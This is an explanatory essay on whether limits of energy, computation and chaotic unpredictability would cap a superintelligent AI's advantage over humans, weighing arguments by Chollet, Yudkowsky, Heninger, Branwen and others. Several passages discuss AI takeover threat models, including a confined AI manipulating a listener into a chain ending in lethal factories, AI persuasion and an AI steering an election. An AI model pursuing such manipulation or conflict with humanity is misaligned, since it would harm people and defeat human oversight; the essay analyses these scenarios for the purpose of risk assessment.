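# Would limits on energy, time and information hold back a capable AI, and how close are humans to the best possible performance?

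## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) that pursued a goal in the world would need energy, time and information, as people do, and would have only limited amounts of each. Researchers, economists and critics of AI disagree about how much this matters. Some think these limits would keep even a very capable AI from doing much more than people can. Others think they leave room for a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both sides point out that people reached the Moon in 1969 and had eradicated smallpox by 1980 with brains that run on about 20 watts each, working lives of a few decades, and knowledge of only part of the relevant physics and biology.

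The 20 watts is the power of one human brain. The Apollo programme employed roughly 400,000 people at its peak, and their brains together used about 8 megawatts, still far less than one large AI data centre uses today. The brains directed the work, but most of what they directed lay outside them. The energy that lifted the rocket came from its fuel, and much of the knowledge came from earlier generations. A resource limit is a bound on the energy, time, computation or information available to whoever pursues a goal. Effectiveness is how much of its goal an agent achieves with the resources it has. The Moon landing and the end of smallpox show high effectiveness under tight limits, at least if we count only the brains' own resources.

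### Two opposite inferences

One argument is that limits on energy, time and information would hold back an AI because they hold back even the ablest humans, and an AI would live in the same world.

In its best-known version, Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, argued in a talk that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the example approvingly. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made the point more carefully in a 2017 essay. He reasoned that if the brain decided how much a person can do, people with extraordinary IQs would solve the problems everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in modern society, would probably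 achieve no more than a clever person does.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a more recent variant in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He observes that physicists do not run the world, that political leaders have power because millions of people accept their authority, and that large achievements come from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, so his examples count against a single brilliant AI becoming powerful on its own much more than against AI becoming powerful at all.

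Other versions of the argument start from physics or mathematics. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a superintelligence would have to take its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon "just like us", and that its heat engines would obey the same Carnot limit, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looked at limits on information. He used a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent (one that updates its beliefs on evidence by the rules of probability) to show that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself. He took this as a reason to think the fear of a runaway superintelligence is misplaced.

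Others draw the opposite inference from the same human record, as encouragement or as a warning. They argue that humans had all of these limits and succeeded anyway, so the limits cannot be decisive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made this argument in several forms. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* describes early humans as a sceptic might have seen them: no claws, no armour, fingers too weak to break a tree, and bodies that could never get hot enough to melt metal. On that evidence, aircraft would have seemed absurd and the manipulation of DNA even more so, yet the brain that would make both possible already existed. The sceptic would have missed that a mind can use one thing to get another, such as fire to get metal and metal to get tools, until how little it started with hardly matters.

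Yudkowsky also answered Chollet directly in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he asks why the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that no human can walk on the Moon. His objection is that Chollet's argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning, applied to another case, would give a conclusion known to be false. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to a different version of the argument from limits. That version says superintelligence is impossible because plans need predictions and much of the world is unpredictable. The same reasoning would imply that humans are impossible, which is false.

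Neither inference proves as much as its users want. Chollet's evidence comes from a narrow range of minds. As MIRI points out, Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so his failure to rule the world is weak evidence about a mind that differed from ours by that much. The example of Hawking and the cat has a similar weakness, because it picks one task on which great intelligence is of little use. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) picks tasks on which it is useful. People are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, and they have no separate part of the brain for each, so some abilities must carry over very widely.

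The hopeful inference has a gap too. A Moon landing is an existence proof, an actual case that shows a thing to be possible, but an existence proof shows only that what has already been done is possible. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that no single brain can match the best human at every task, so one brain doesn't even prove that a machine could do so with the resources of one brain (AI Impacts, 2022). The human population as a whole does show that a system can do any task as well as the most proficient person, and can take on one more task for about the price of that person's labour. Concluding that a machine could far surpass humanity takes further premises about what is possible above the human level.

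### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether any limits apply to every possible mind, whether those limits prevent large achievements, and how far the best possible performance is above human performance. A person can believe that such limits exist and still hold almost any view on the other two questions.

Few people dispute that some limits apply to every mind. Even Yudkowsky, who rates AI's potential highly, grants that the smartest mind could not expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. Other limits are specific to biological brains. A brain has to run on what its owner eats, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. AI Impacts lists energy use and head size among the evolutionary constraints on brains that would not apply to artificial ones. The brain's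 20-watt power use is therefore a fact about human anatomy. An AI might be subject to the Carnot limit and still have a million times the power supply of a brain.

Limits prevent some large achievements but not others. The Apollo navigators could not compute a perfect path to the Moon in advance, so they measured the spacecraft's position on the way and corrected its course. Workers in the smallpox campaign could not predict where the next outbreak would occur, so they searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. Both groups lacked information and found a method that needed less of it. For other goals, no such method exists, or nobody has found one. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon three months from now, so a goal that truly depended on knowing this would be out of reach.

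Answering either of the other questions does not settle how far humans are from the best possible performance. In computing, for example, there is a physical limit, but today's machines are far from it. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and ordinary computers erase bits all the time, so their efficiency has a maximum. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates this maximum at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. That is a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

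Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of concluding that there is nothing to worry about because a limit exists. He points out that a supernova's heat is also finite, yet a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Concluding that a better mind would get much farther because humans got this far is no sounder. People may already have found most of the order in the world that any mind could exploit, and what remains may be close to noise. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* treats whether this is so as the key question. It finds no principled reason to assume that little order is left, and adds that anyone who did assume it would also have to explain why human science should be about to stall. This argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't measure how much order remains.

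### Ceiling, headroom and three kinds of task

Two terms make the question of distance easier to handle. The ceiling on a task is the best performance that any agent could reach under given resources. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. If C is the ceiling and H the best that humans do, both on the same task and the same scale, then

headroom = C − H.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses the word in nearly this sense, to mean the gap between human intellectual abilities and the best possible ones.

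In this subtraction, C depends on the resources available, since the best move anyone could find in a second may be worse than the best they could find in a day. H depends on who counts as human. A lone person, a team, and a team with computers and specialised AI programs will perform at three different levels, so a writer who means the team with computers will see much less headroom than one who means a lone person. AI Impacts points out that the slope also matters, meaning how much skill each increase in intelligence adds. Even if the ceiling is very high, skill could rise so slowly that an AI somewhat more intelligent than people would perform only slightly better.

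Three games show how much the gap between human performance and the best possible performance varies by task. In tic-tac-toe, most people learn as children how to force a draw every time. No one can do better than a draw against sound play, so most people can reach the ceiling and the headroom is zero.

Chess is much harder, and humans fall short of the best possible play, because the best program has been stronger than the best person since 1997. The programs' lead over humans is the minimum headroom, and perfect play could be better still.

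A pinball's path is chaotic, which means that small differences at the start grow exponentially and prediction fails after a limited time. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, calculated that an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of one of the table's disks within 12 bounces. No player, however intelligent, could plan a shot through that many collisions, so humans are bad at it and anything else would be too. The headroom is small because the ceiling is low, whereas in tic-tac-toe it is small because people have already reached the ceiling.

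A reader commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong version of Heninger's essay, fairly objected that it never shows where the limit on playing pinball is, or that there is one. Predicting the ball and scoring points are different tasks. A good player can aim for parts of the table where the ball's motion is easier to predict, and AI Impacts itself accepts that a machine could beat a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic regions. So the calculation shows that prediction is tightly limited, but not how well a player could score without predicting any better. Any argument that infers limits on what a mind can do from limits on what it can predict has the same gap.

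Most practical work contains all three kinds of task. In a vaccination campaign, counting the doses in a box is like tic-tac-toe, finding the best routes to get scarce vaccine to thousands of villages is more like chess, and predicting which village the next outbreak will begin in may be like pinball. There is therefore no single answer to how close humans are to the ceiling in the campaign as a whole.

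Headroom can lie in speed, cost or scale as well as in the quality of the result. AI Impacts lists some everyday tasks where people already get most of the possible value, such as choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number. A machine could still do these tasks faster or at lower cost. A program that plays tic-tac-toe no better than a ten-year-old can finish millions of games while the child plays one. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that even if human thinking is already close to the best possible, people cannot multiply human minds at will, whereas anyone with the money can build more data centres and run more copies of an AI. Humans may be ahead on energy use, though, because the brain runs on only 20 watts. A machine that equalled a person's work but needed a thousand times the energy would have a poor claim to be ahead.

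Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that an AI could far outperform humanity at the skills that decide a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, forecasting and inventing weapons. A hostile superintelligence would probably have a serious advantage if people were far below the ceiling on those skills, but less of one if they were near it, perhaps with the help of specialised AI programs. AI Impacts gives this as a major reason for studying headroom. However, an average over all skills would be a poor guide to the risk. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. If they are right, humans could lose a conflict despite being close to perfect at most skills.

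## The case that the same limits would hold back any mind

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue from chaos theory that a more capable mind can't always see further ahead than a less capable one. It always could in the world that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, where an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object could calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson allow their hypothetical superintelligence unlimited cognitive ability, computing power and memory, and require only that it obey the laws of physics. Any limit on that mind would therefore also apply to every weaker one, human or artificial.

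Laplace's intellect needed exact knowledge, which nobody has. Instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, heat keeps atoms in random motion, and quantum mechanics adds further uncertainty. Often a small error about the present leads to only a small error about the future, so astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead from slightly inaccurate positions of the Earth and Moon. In a chaotic system such as pinball, however, the error grows exponentially.

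### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount δ. After a time t the error will have grown to about δ × e^(λt), where e is roughly 2.718 and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow in that system. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast fails when the error reaches Δ, and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

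t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A cleverer forecaster cannot change λ, which is a property of the system, or Δ, which depends on what the forecast is for. Better instruments can reduce δ, but because δ sits inside a logarithm the reward is small. Cutting the initial error to a tenth adds the same fixed time, (ln 10)/λ, whether the forecaster began with a crude instrument or the best in the world.

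Heninger's pinball table shows how little that can be. In *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, the ball moves among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between them is 5 centimetres. A ball that strikes a curved disk slightly away from the expected point bounces off at a slightly different angle, and it drifts further from its expected path on the way to the next disk. The geometry multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5, at every bounce. If we count time in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61. The number of bounces before the error reaches one centimetre is then:

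| Initial error | Growth needed to reach 1 cm | Bounces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 10 times | 1.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 10,000 times | 5.7 |
| 1 nanometre | 10 million times | 10.0 |
| 1 picometre | 10 billion times | 14.3 |

An error of one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre, grows to a centimetre after about 6 bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to a picometre, delays this by only about 9 bounces.

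A picometre is about a hundredth of the width of an atom. Heninger treats one atom's width as the best possible precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how exactly an object can have both a position and a velocity. For something as heavy as a steel ball, the principle allows much greater precision, though the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably prevent it. His argument still holds, because even a millionfold improvement on his figure would add only those 9 bounces.

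*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) applies essentially the same formula to any agent that works by an algorithm. Ganguly adds that no such agent could calculate its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. It would have to solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Ganguly only sketches a proof, and his result applies only to a single method that would work for every chaotic environment. Forecasters can still learn from experience how long their predictions of one system hold up, as weather services do.

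For the weather, that experience suggests a practical limit of about 10 days. Beyond that, Heninger and Johnson note, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on the place's usual weather. The absolute limit may not be much longer. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe simulations in which tiny disturbances grow where warm, moist air is rising, then spread until they affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

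Fluids such as air may be even harder to predict than the formula implies. Under the formula, a forecaster can extend the horizon indefinitely, though slowly, by improving the measurements. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, says that for fluids the horizon seems to be fixed, however small the initial error. The usual explanation is that small eddies change faster than large ones, so each finer level of detail adds less time than the one before, and the total gain may be a finite number of days.

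Some chaotic systems can be predicted for much longer. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with only a few variables each, and the best forecasts stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, so over 24 Lyapunov times an error grows by a factor of about 26 billion. The most successful models were general machine-learning programs with no built-in knowledge of chaos. The formula still applies to them, since forecasts that long require extremely precise data.

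### What stays predictable, and whether people do

A forecaster can often predict averages beyond the horizon. Next July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, whatever the weather on any one day. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room. Each molecule moves chaotically, yet the gas as a whole follows a simple law, pV = nRT, which relates its pressure p, volume V, amount n and temperature T through a constant R. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people can, and might find patterns that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also shift unpredictably, so even the averages can't be predicted.

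They think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable for such reasons. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, which is mixed. Single neurons can behave chaotically in realistic conditions. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and humans, the cells responded to every flash in the same way at up to 9 flashes a second. Above that rate the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it was chaotic. Recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic or merely noisy. AI Impacts concludes that some of what a brain does is unpredictable on time scales of less than a second, even to someone with the best possible knowledge of its state.

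This would rule out certain stories about AI manipulation. In one that AI Impacts describes, a confined AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could understand, ending with factories that can kill everyone. No mind could plan such a chain, because chaos would make some step in it unpredictable. Nor could an AI test a thousand sentences on a simulation of someone's brain and count on the real person to react the same way. The best model of a person may be the rough kind that people already use when they imagine themselves in someone else's place. AI Impacts infers that the upper limit on persuasion could be fairly low.

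That inference is much weaker than the mathematics behind it. A telephone fraudster only needs to know that frightened people often read out their passwords, not which of a victim's neurons will fire, and a fraudster who fails with one person can ring another. This kind of persuasion depends on statistical patterns and short-term predictions, which often remain reliable despite chaos. AI Impacts grants that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance, and says it had not yet made the obvious check of how far the most skilled human manipulators get.

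### Problems whose cost outruns their size

Another argument, which would apply even in a world without chaos, is based on how much more computation a problem needs as it gets larger. If the computation grows in proportion to the problem's size, a trillion times more computing power can solve a problem a trillion times larger. If it grows with the square of the size, the same increase can solve a problem only a million times larger. In the worst cases, the computation doubles with every element added, so a trillionfold increase in power, which is about 40 doublings, allows only about 40 more elements.

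The writer and technologist Ramez Naam made the case with an example from chemistry, in an essay that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. Chemists have modelled molecules on computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, yet the work is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need computing power that grows with the square of the problem's size. Naam suspected that designing a mind is at least as hard. If so, he calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, since 1.4 is roughly the square root of 2. That successor would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so a runaway cycle of self-improvement would never start.

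The 70% figure depends on the odd assumption that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build only another 1, although the human team had just built a 2. In a follow-up essay, Naam instead assumed that a designer at 1 can build a 2, with difficulty still growing with the square of the intelligence being built. The AI at 2 then builds a successor at about 2.8, which builds one at about 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. Self-improvement still runs out, as Naam said it would, but only after reaching four times the original team's intelligence without any new hardware. The exact limit depends on the starting assumptions, but the example shows that diminishing returns can end an AI's self-improvement at a level far above the human one.

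In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes a more sweeping argument, based on the number of possibilities. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess can be played in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways (30⁶⁰), which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ 500-word answers. No computer could ever check all the possibilities in either case. A goal such as removing every possible obstacle to a plan would involve even more possibilities, so Heylighen concludes that no AI could achieve it, however intelligent.

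With numbers this large, no mind could check every possibility, but success rarely requires that. Chess programs beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ games, and language models write 500-word answers in seconds. Heylighen himself explains that the models have learned from human writing which few continuations are worth considering. An AI with a dangerous goal could take similar shortcuts and would have to deal only with the obstacles actually in its way. Heylighen answers that a model that learns from people what is relevant also learns their values. That may be so, but it is a claim about the AI's goals and doesn't show that the AI would be unable to achieve a dangerous one.

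Theorems about hard problems leave a similar gap, since most of them concern exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have found the best route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Naam also gave protein folding as an example of an exponentially hard problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein shapes and now predicts many others accurately without having to simulate the folding.

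The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the same essay quotes, makes this point about P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. If the conjecture is true, it probably limits brains as much as computers. He writes that to defeat humanity, robots wouldn't need to solve such problems perfectly, only better than we do.

### From a low ceiling to a small advantage

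Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reports that Anderson in 2010 and Lawrence in 2016 both argued that, past a certain point, more intelligence brings only limited benefit. To look further ahead, a mind has to weigh a rapidly growing number of possibilities, which takes exponentially more computation, while noise makes its models less and less reliable. This combines the arguments from chaos and computation and extends them from prediction to intelligence. Sotala, like many researchers, defines intelligence largely as the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal, so a limit on prediction would also limit intelligence in that sense.

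Heylighen takes much the same view today. He argues that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-defined problems such as theorem proving and chess, but helps much less with societies, markets or ecosystems, because reliable information about them is limited. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has moment-to-moment data on people's feelings and circumstances.

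The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) make this point precise in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Fewer than 2% of the people whom American election pollsters approach often respond. Suppose that exactly 2% respond, and that 55% of them favour one candidate. The candidate's true support could be anywhere from 1.1% to 99.1%, because the other 98% might all be against or all in favour. Polling more people in the same way doesn't narrow this range. Narrowing it requires either a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't respond, and stronger assumptions are less credible. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI systems will handle such problems better than people do. However, their argument concerns what anyone can infer from given data, and a capable AI could look for better data, though that might take a long time.

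All of these results limit performance on particular tasks, and people who expect superintelligence mostly accept them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) grants that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists limits ranging from the speed of light to theorems of logic, but adds that such limits rarely show whether a concrete achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible.

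The limits would keep an AI from greatly outdoing humans only if humans are already close to the ceiling. In the formula for headroom, C − H, the limits restrict the best possible performance, C, but don't determine the best human performance, H. In 1950, weather forecasts were useful for only a day or two, though the atmosphere was just as chaotic as it is now. A proof that nobody could forecast beyond two weeks would not have shown meteorologists then how much better later forecasts would be. Sotala likewise objects to Anderson and Lawrence that limits to prediction don't imply that humans are particularly near them.

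Chaos comes closest to supplying the missing assumption, because how far ahead one can predict grows only with the logarithm of the precision of one's measurements. If a person can measure the pinball's position to a micrometre and an AI can measure it to a nanometre, the AI's measurement is a thousand times more precise, but it can predict only 10 bounces ahead, compared with the person's 6. Those four extra bounces might still be enough to win every bet on where the ball will go. This limit also matters only where success depends on predicting a chaotic system in detail. The argument therefore has to assume that the tasks that decide who gets their way are mostly of this kind, and that an AI could not avoid the problem by correcting course as it goes, as people often do. Heninger and Johnson don't assume this, and they say there are undoubtedly many tasks on which a superintelligence would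 have ample room to do better than humans.

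## The reply that humans succeed under the same limits

The people who landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox lived with the same chaos and the same hard problems that an AI would face. One way to test the argument from limits is therefore to put humans in the AI's place. In the version that starts from chaos, the argument runs like this:

1. An agent can achieve an ambitious goal only by planning, and planning requires prediction.
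2. Much of the world is chaotic, and no agent can predict a chaotic system for long.
3. So no agent can plan well enough to achieve an ambitious goal.
4. A superintelligence would be an agent, so it could not achieve an ambitious goal.

The first three lines apply to any agent. If they were true, humans could not have achieved ambitious goals, so something in them must be wrong. The step to line 3 is the weak point, because a plan may need only short predictions, or predictions about parts of the world that aren't chaotic. The Apollo navigators had to predict the Moon's position three days ahead, but not the weather in Houston.

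Few people hold the argument in so blunt a form, and Heninger and Johnson don't. Setting it out helps to show how much the human record can establish. The reasoning from that record also has four steps:

1. Humans are subject to the limits on energy, time, computation and prediction that apply to every mind.
2. Humans have landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox.
3. If an agent has done something under certain limits, those limits do not make it impossible.
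4. So these limits do not make achievements of this kind impossible.

This argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth. The four lines don't imply a fifth, that an AI under the same limits could do far more than humans have done. If every task were like tic-tac-toe and people already did all of them perfectly, the four lines could still be true, but no AI could do any task better. To reach the fifth line, one would have to show that much greater achievements are possible under the same limits, and that an AI could acquire the skill and resources for them.

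Someone who expects limits to hold AI back can also fall back on a weaker claim, that a better mind would do only slightly better than a human one. Human successes don't refute this claim, because it uses human performance as the baseline. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* applies the same reasoning to two nematodes, with 302 neurons each, who debate whether a "transworm" with many more neurons could do much that they can't. The sceptical worm argues that finding the best route through a maze gets exponentially harder as the maze grows, so a worm with a thousand neurons would need over three times the food and do hardly any better. The worm is right about mazes, but this doesn't show that a larger brain would add little. In the story, a human developer flattens the worms' manure heap a week later to build houses, which is far beyond anything the worms could do.

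Branwen makes the same point with real animals. A fly has about 250,000 neurons and a mouse has 71 million, but a mouse isn't 284 times as intelligent. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times better at catching mice. Each extra neuron seems to add less than the one before, yet this didn't prevent humans, with 86 billion, from transforming the planet. The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, though, because elephants have 267 billion and no technology, which Branwen attributes partly to the demands of their huge bodies. The jump from cats to humans also doesn't show that another jump beyond humans is possible.

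### Steering what nobody can predict

Pinball professionals succeed despite chaos by keeping the ball away from it. Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* describes how they catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. A reviewer of the essay on LessWrong quotes a claim that the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue. Heninger finds this style of play rather boring to watch, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

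Feedback explains why control can be much easier than prediction. In Heninger's example, an error in the ball's position grows fivefold at every bounce. To predict the ball's position to within a centimetre after 100 bounces, an observer would have to know its starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres. This is hopeless, since even an atomic nucleus is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across. But a player who can measure the ball to the nearest millimetre after every bounce, and nudge it back towards the intended path, can keep it close to that path indefinitely. The error grows from 1 millimetre to 5 with each bounce, and the player brings it back to 1. The player never has to predict more than one bounce ahead. For an agent that can intervene, the prediction horizon is the longest the agent can leave the system alone between corrections.

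How hard a system is to predict does affect how hard it is to control, although the reviewer concludes that the two are unrelated. Control engineers have proved that holding an unstable system steady requires receiving information about it at least as fast as its errors grow. If an error grows fivefold at each bounce, the player needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce for each direction in which errors grow. The player can therefore manage without an impossibly exact first measurement, but still needs a small, steady supply of information.

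Some unstable systems need no measurement at all. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down on its pivot soon falls over. If a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, however, the pendulum stays upright, and it returns there after a light push. For a simple pendulum of length l this happens when

aω > √(2gl),

where a is the distance the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 20-centimetre pendulum and a movement of 1 centimetre, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. The motor has no sensor to detect which way the pendulum is leaning. Fast vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hinged to the end of another and which swings chaotically when left to itself.

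Another commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* generalises from such examples, arguing that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another, so an agent with plenty of one can manage with less of the others. The hot gas in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple controllers can hold it because they react even faster. At the Ishikawa laboratory in Tokyo, a robot hand wins at rock-paper-scissors without any model of its opponent's thinking. A high-speed camera detects the shape the person's hand is starting to make, and the robot makes the winning shape in time, which no human could do. The robot's advantage comes from speed alone, since it predicts no further ahead than people do.

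Control also has limits, as efforts to control the weather show. The mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture in about 1950 that the physicist Freeman Dyson later summarised as a plan to predict every stable process and control every unstable one. From 1962 to 1983 the US government tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds with silver iodide, but it never showed that this worked. In a chaotic system, a small push in the right place can have a huge effect, but choosing a push that will have a large effect weeks later requires the very prediction that chaos prevents. The pinball player avoids this problem by making a new correction after every bounce, but nobody has enough instruments or power to do the same for the atmosphere. Control is also harder when other agents oppose it. An AI that tried to steer an election would face campaigners who were correcting the course in their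 own favour.

An agent that can neither predict nor control something can often pursue its goal another way. The same commenter suggests that a government worried about hurricane damage could change its tax and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts. That plan needs only statistics on where hurricanes tend to strike.

### Why hard problems still leave room for better solvers

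Branwen considers every step of the argument from computational complexity doubtful or false. The argument is that most tasks that matter belong to hard classes of problem, which an agent can solve only at small sizes, so the best agent would solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. Solving those larger problems would bring only slightly greater rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

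Many of Branwen's counterexamples come from ordinary human engineering. Engineers can accept nearly perfect answers, as with the route through 1.9 million cities, and the real problems they face are often much easier than the worst case. The satisfiability problem, for example, is to determine whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Like the travelling salesman problem, it is very hard in the worst case. But he cites a planning program that solved a case with 19.89 million variables and about 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds. The number of possible combinations in that case has about six million digits. The program never had to undo a guess, so the case was far easier than its size suggests.

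People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human at finding its way around, so the owner puts lines or barcodes on the floor for it to follow. Similarly, much encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency mostly worked around that problem. It intercepted computers in the post and added its own hardware, tapped cables, and exploited faults in software. These methods can expose messages even if factoring is as hard as everyone thought.

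Complexity theory also leaves out how fast a machine or program runs, and Branwen suggests that better hardware and code could make the largest solvable problem several times bigger. He is right about many problems, but not about those where the work needed really does grow exponentially with size. On those problems, an agent that works 10,000 times more efficiently than another can handle only about 13 more elements, and it would need a shortcut, such as an approximation, to do much better.

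He also argues that a slightly better performance can bring a much better result. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A small edge in each move adds up to a larger edge in the game and a still larger one in the match. This depends on chess being a contest, where being a little better than the opponent is enough to win. Even if a slightly better drug takes the whole market from its rival, it cures hardly any more patients.

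These replies rebut the claim that the theorems prove AI must be weak, but they don't show that it would be strong. Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows, at most, that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. He says that deriving a useful limit requires working out how well an agent can perform particular tasks with a given amount of computing, how it might get more computing, and what the economic or military consequences would be.

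### Whether people have already used most of the world's order

Someone could accept all this and still expect little from AI. Perhaps the world has a limited number of regularities to exploit, such as the predictable orbits of planets, and people have already found most of them.

The usual reply is that human progress would then have to be nearly over too, since human researchers are searching the same stock of discoveries. The physicist Albert Michelson made a similar prediction in 1894, when he said that scientists had discovered the most important fundamental laws and facts of physics. Within three years physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. His mistake shows how badly an expert can misjudge what remains to be found, though it doesn't show that every later prediction will be wrong.

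Continued progress would not settle the matter, however. A mining company can keep up its output for decades from ever poorer ore by employing more people and larger machines, and science may be similar. A sceptic about AI who expects human progress to continue has to hold that enough order remains for, say, another century of human discoveries but too little for an AI to get far ahead. That is consistent only if the AI couldn't make those discoveries much sooner. If it could make them in ten years, it would be far ahead of humanity for most of the century, even if it then had nothing left to discover. How quickly it could make them depends partly on how long the experiments take.

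The stock of regularities is also not fixed, because people create them as well as find them. A computer chip behaves predictably because engineers designed it to, and a nut from one factory fits a bolt of the same standard size from another because manufacturers agreed on the thread. An agent that could build things would have some control over how much regularity it could use.

### Eight billion brains and thousands of years

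Human success draws on far more energy than the 20 watts that one brain uses. Eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a LessWrong post that disputes Yudkowsky's forecasts, points out that the vast majority of the energy humans produce doesn't go into running brains. Humanity consumes roughly 20 terawatts in total, more than 100 times what its brains use.

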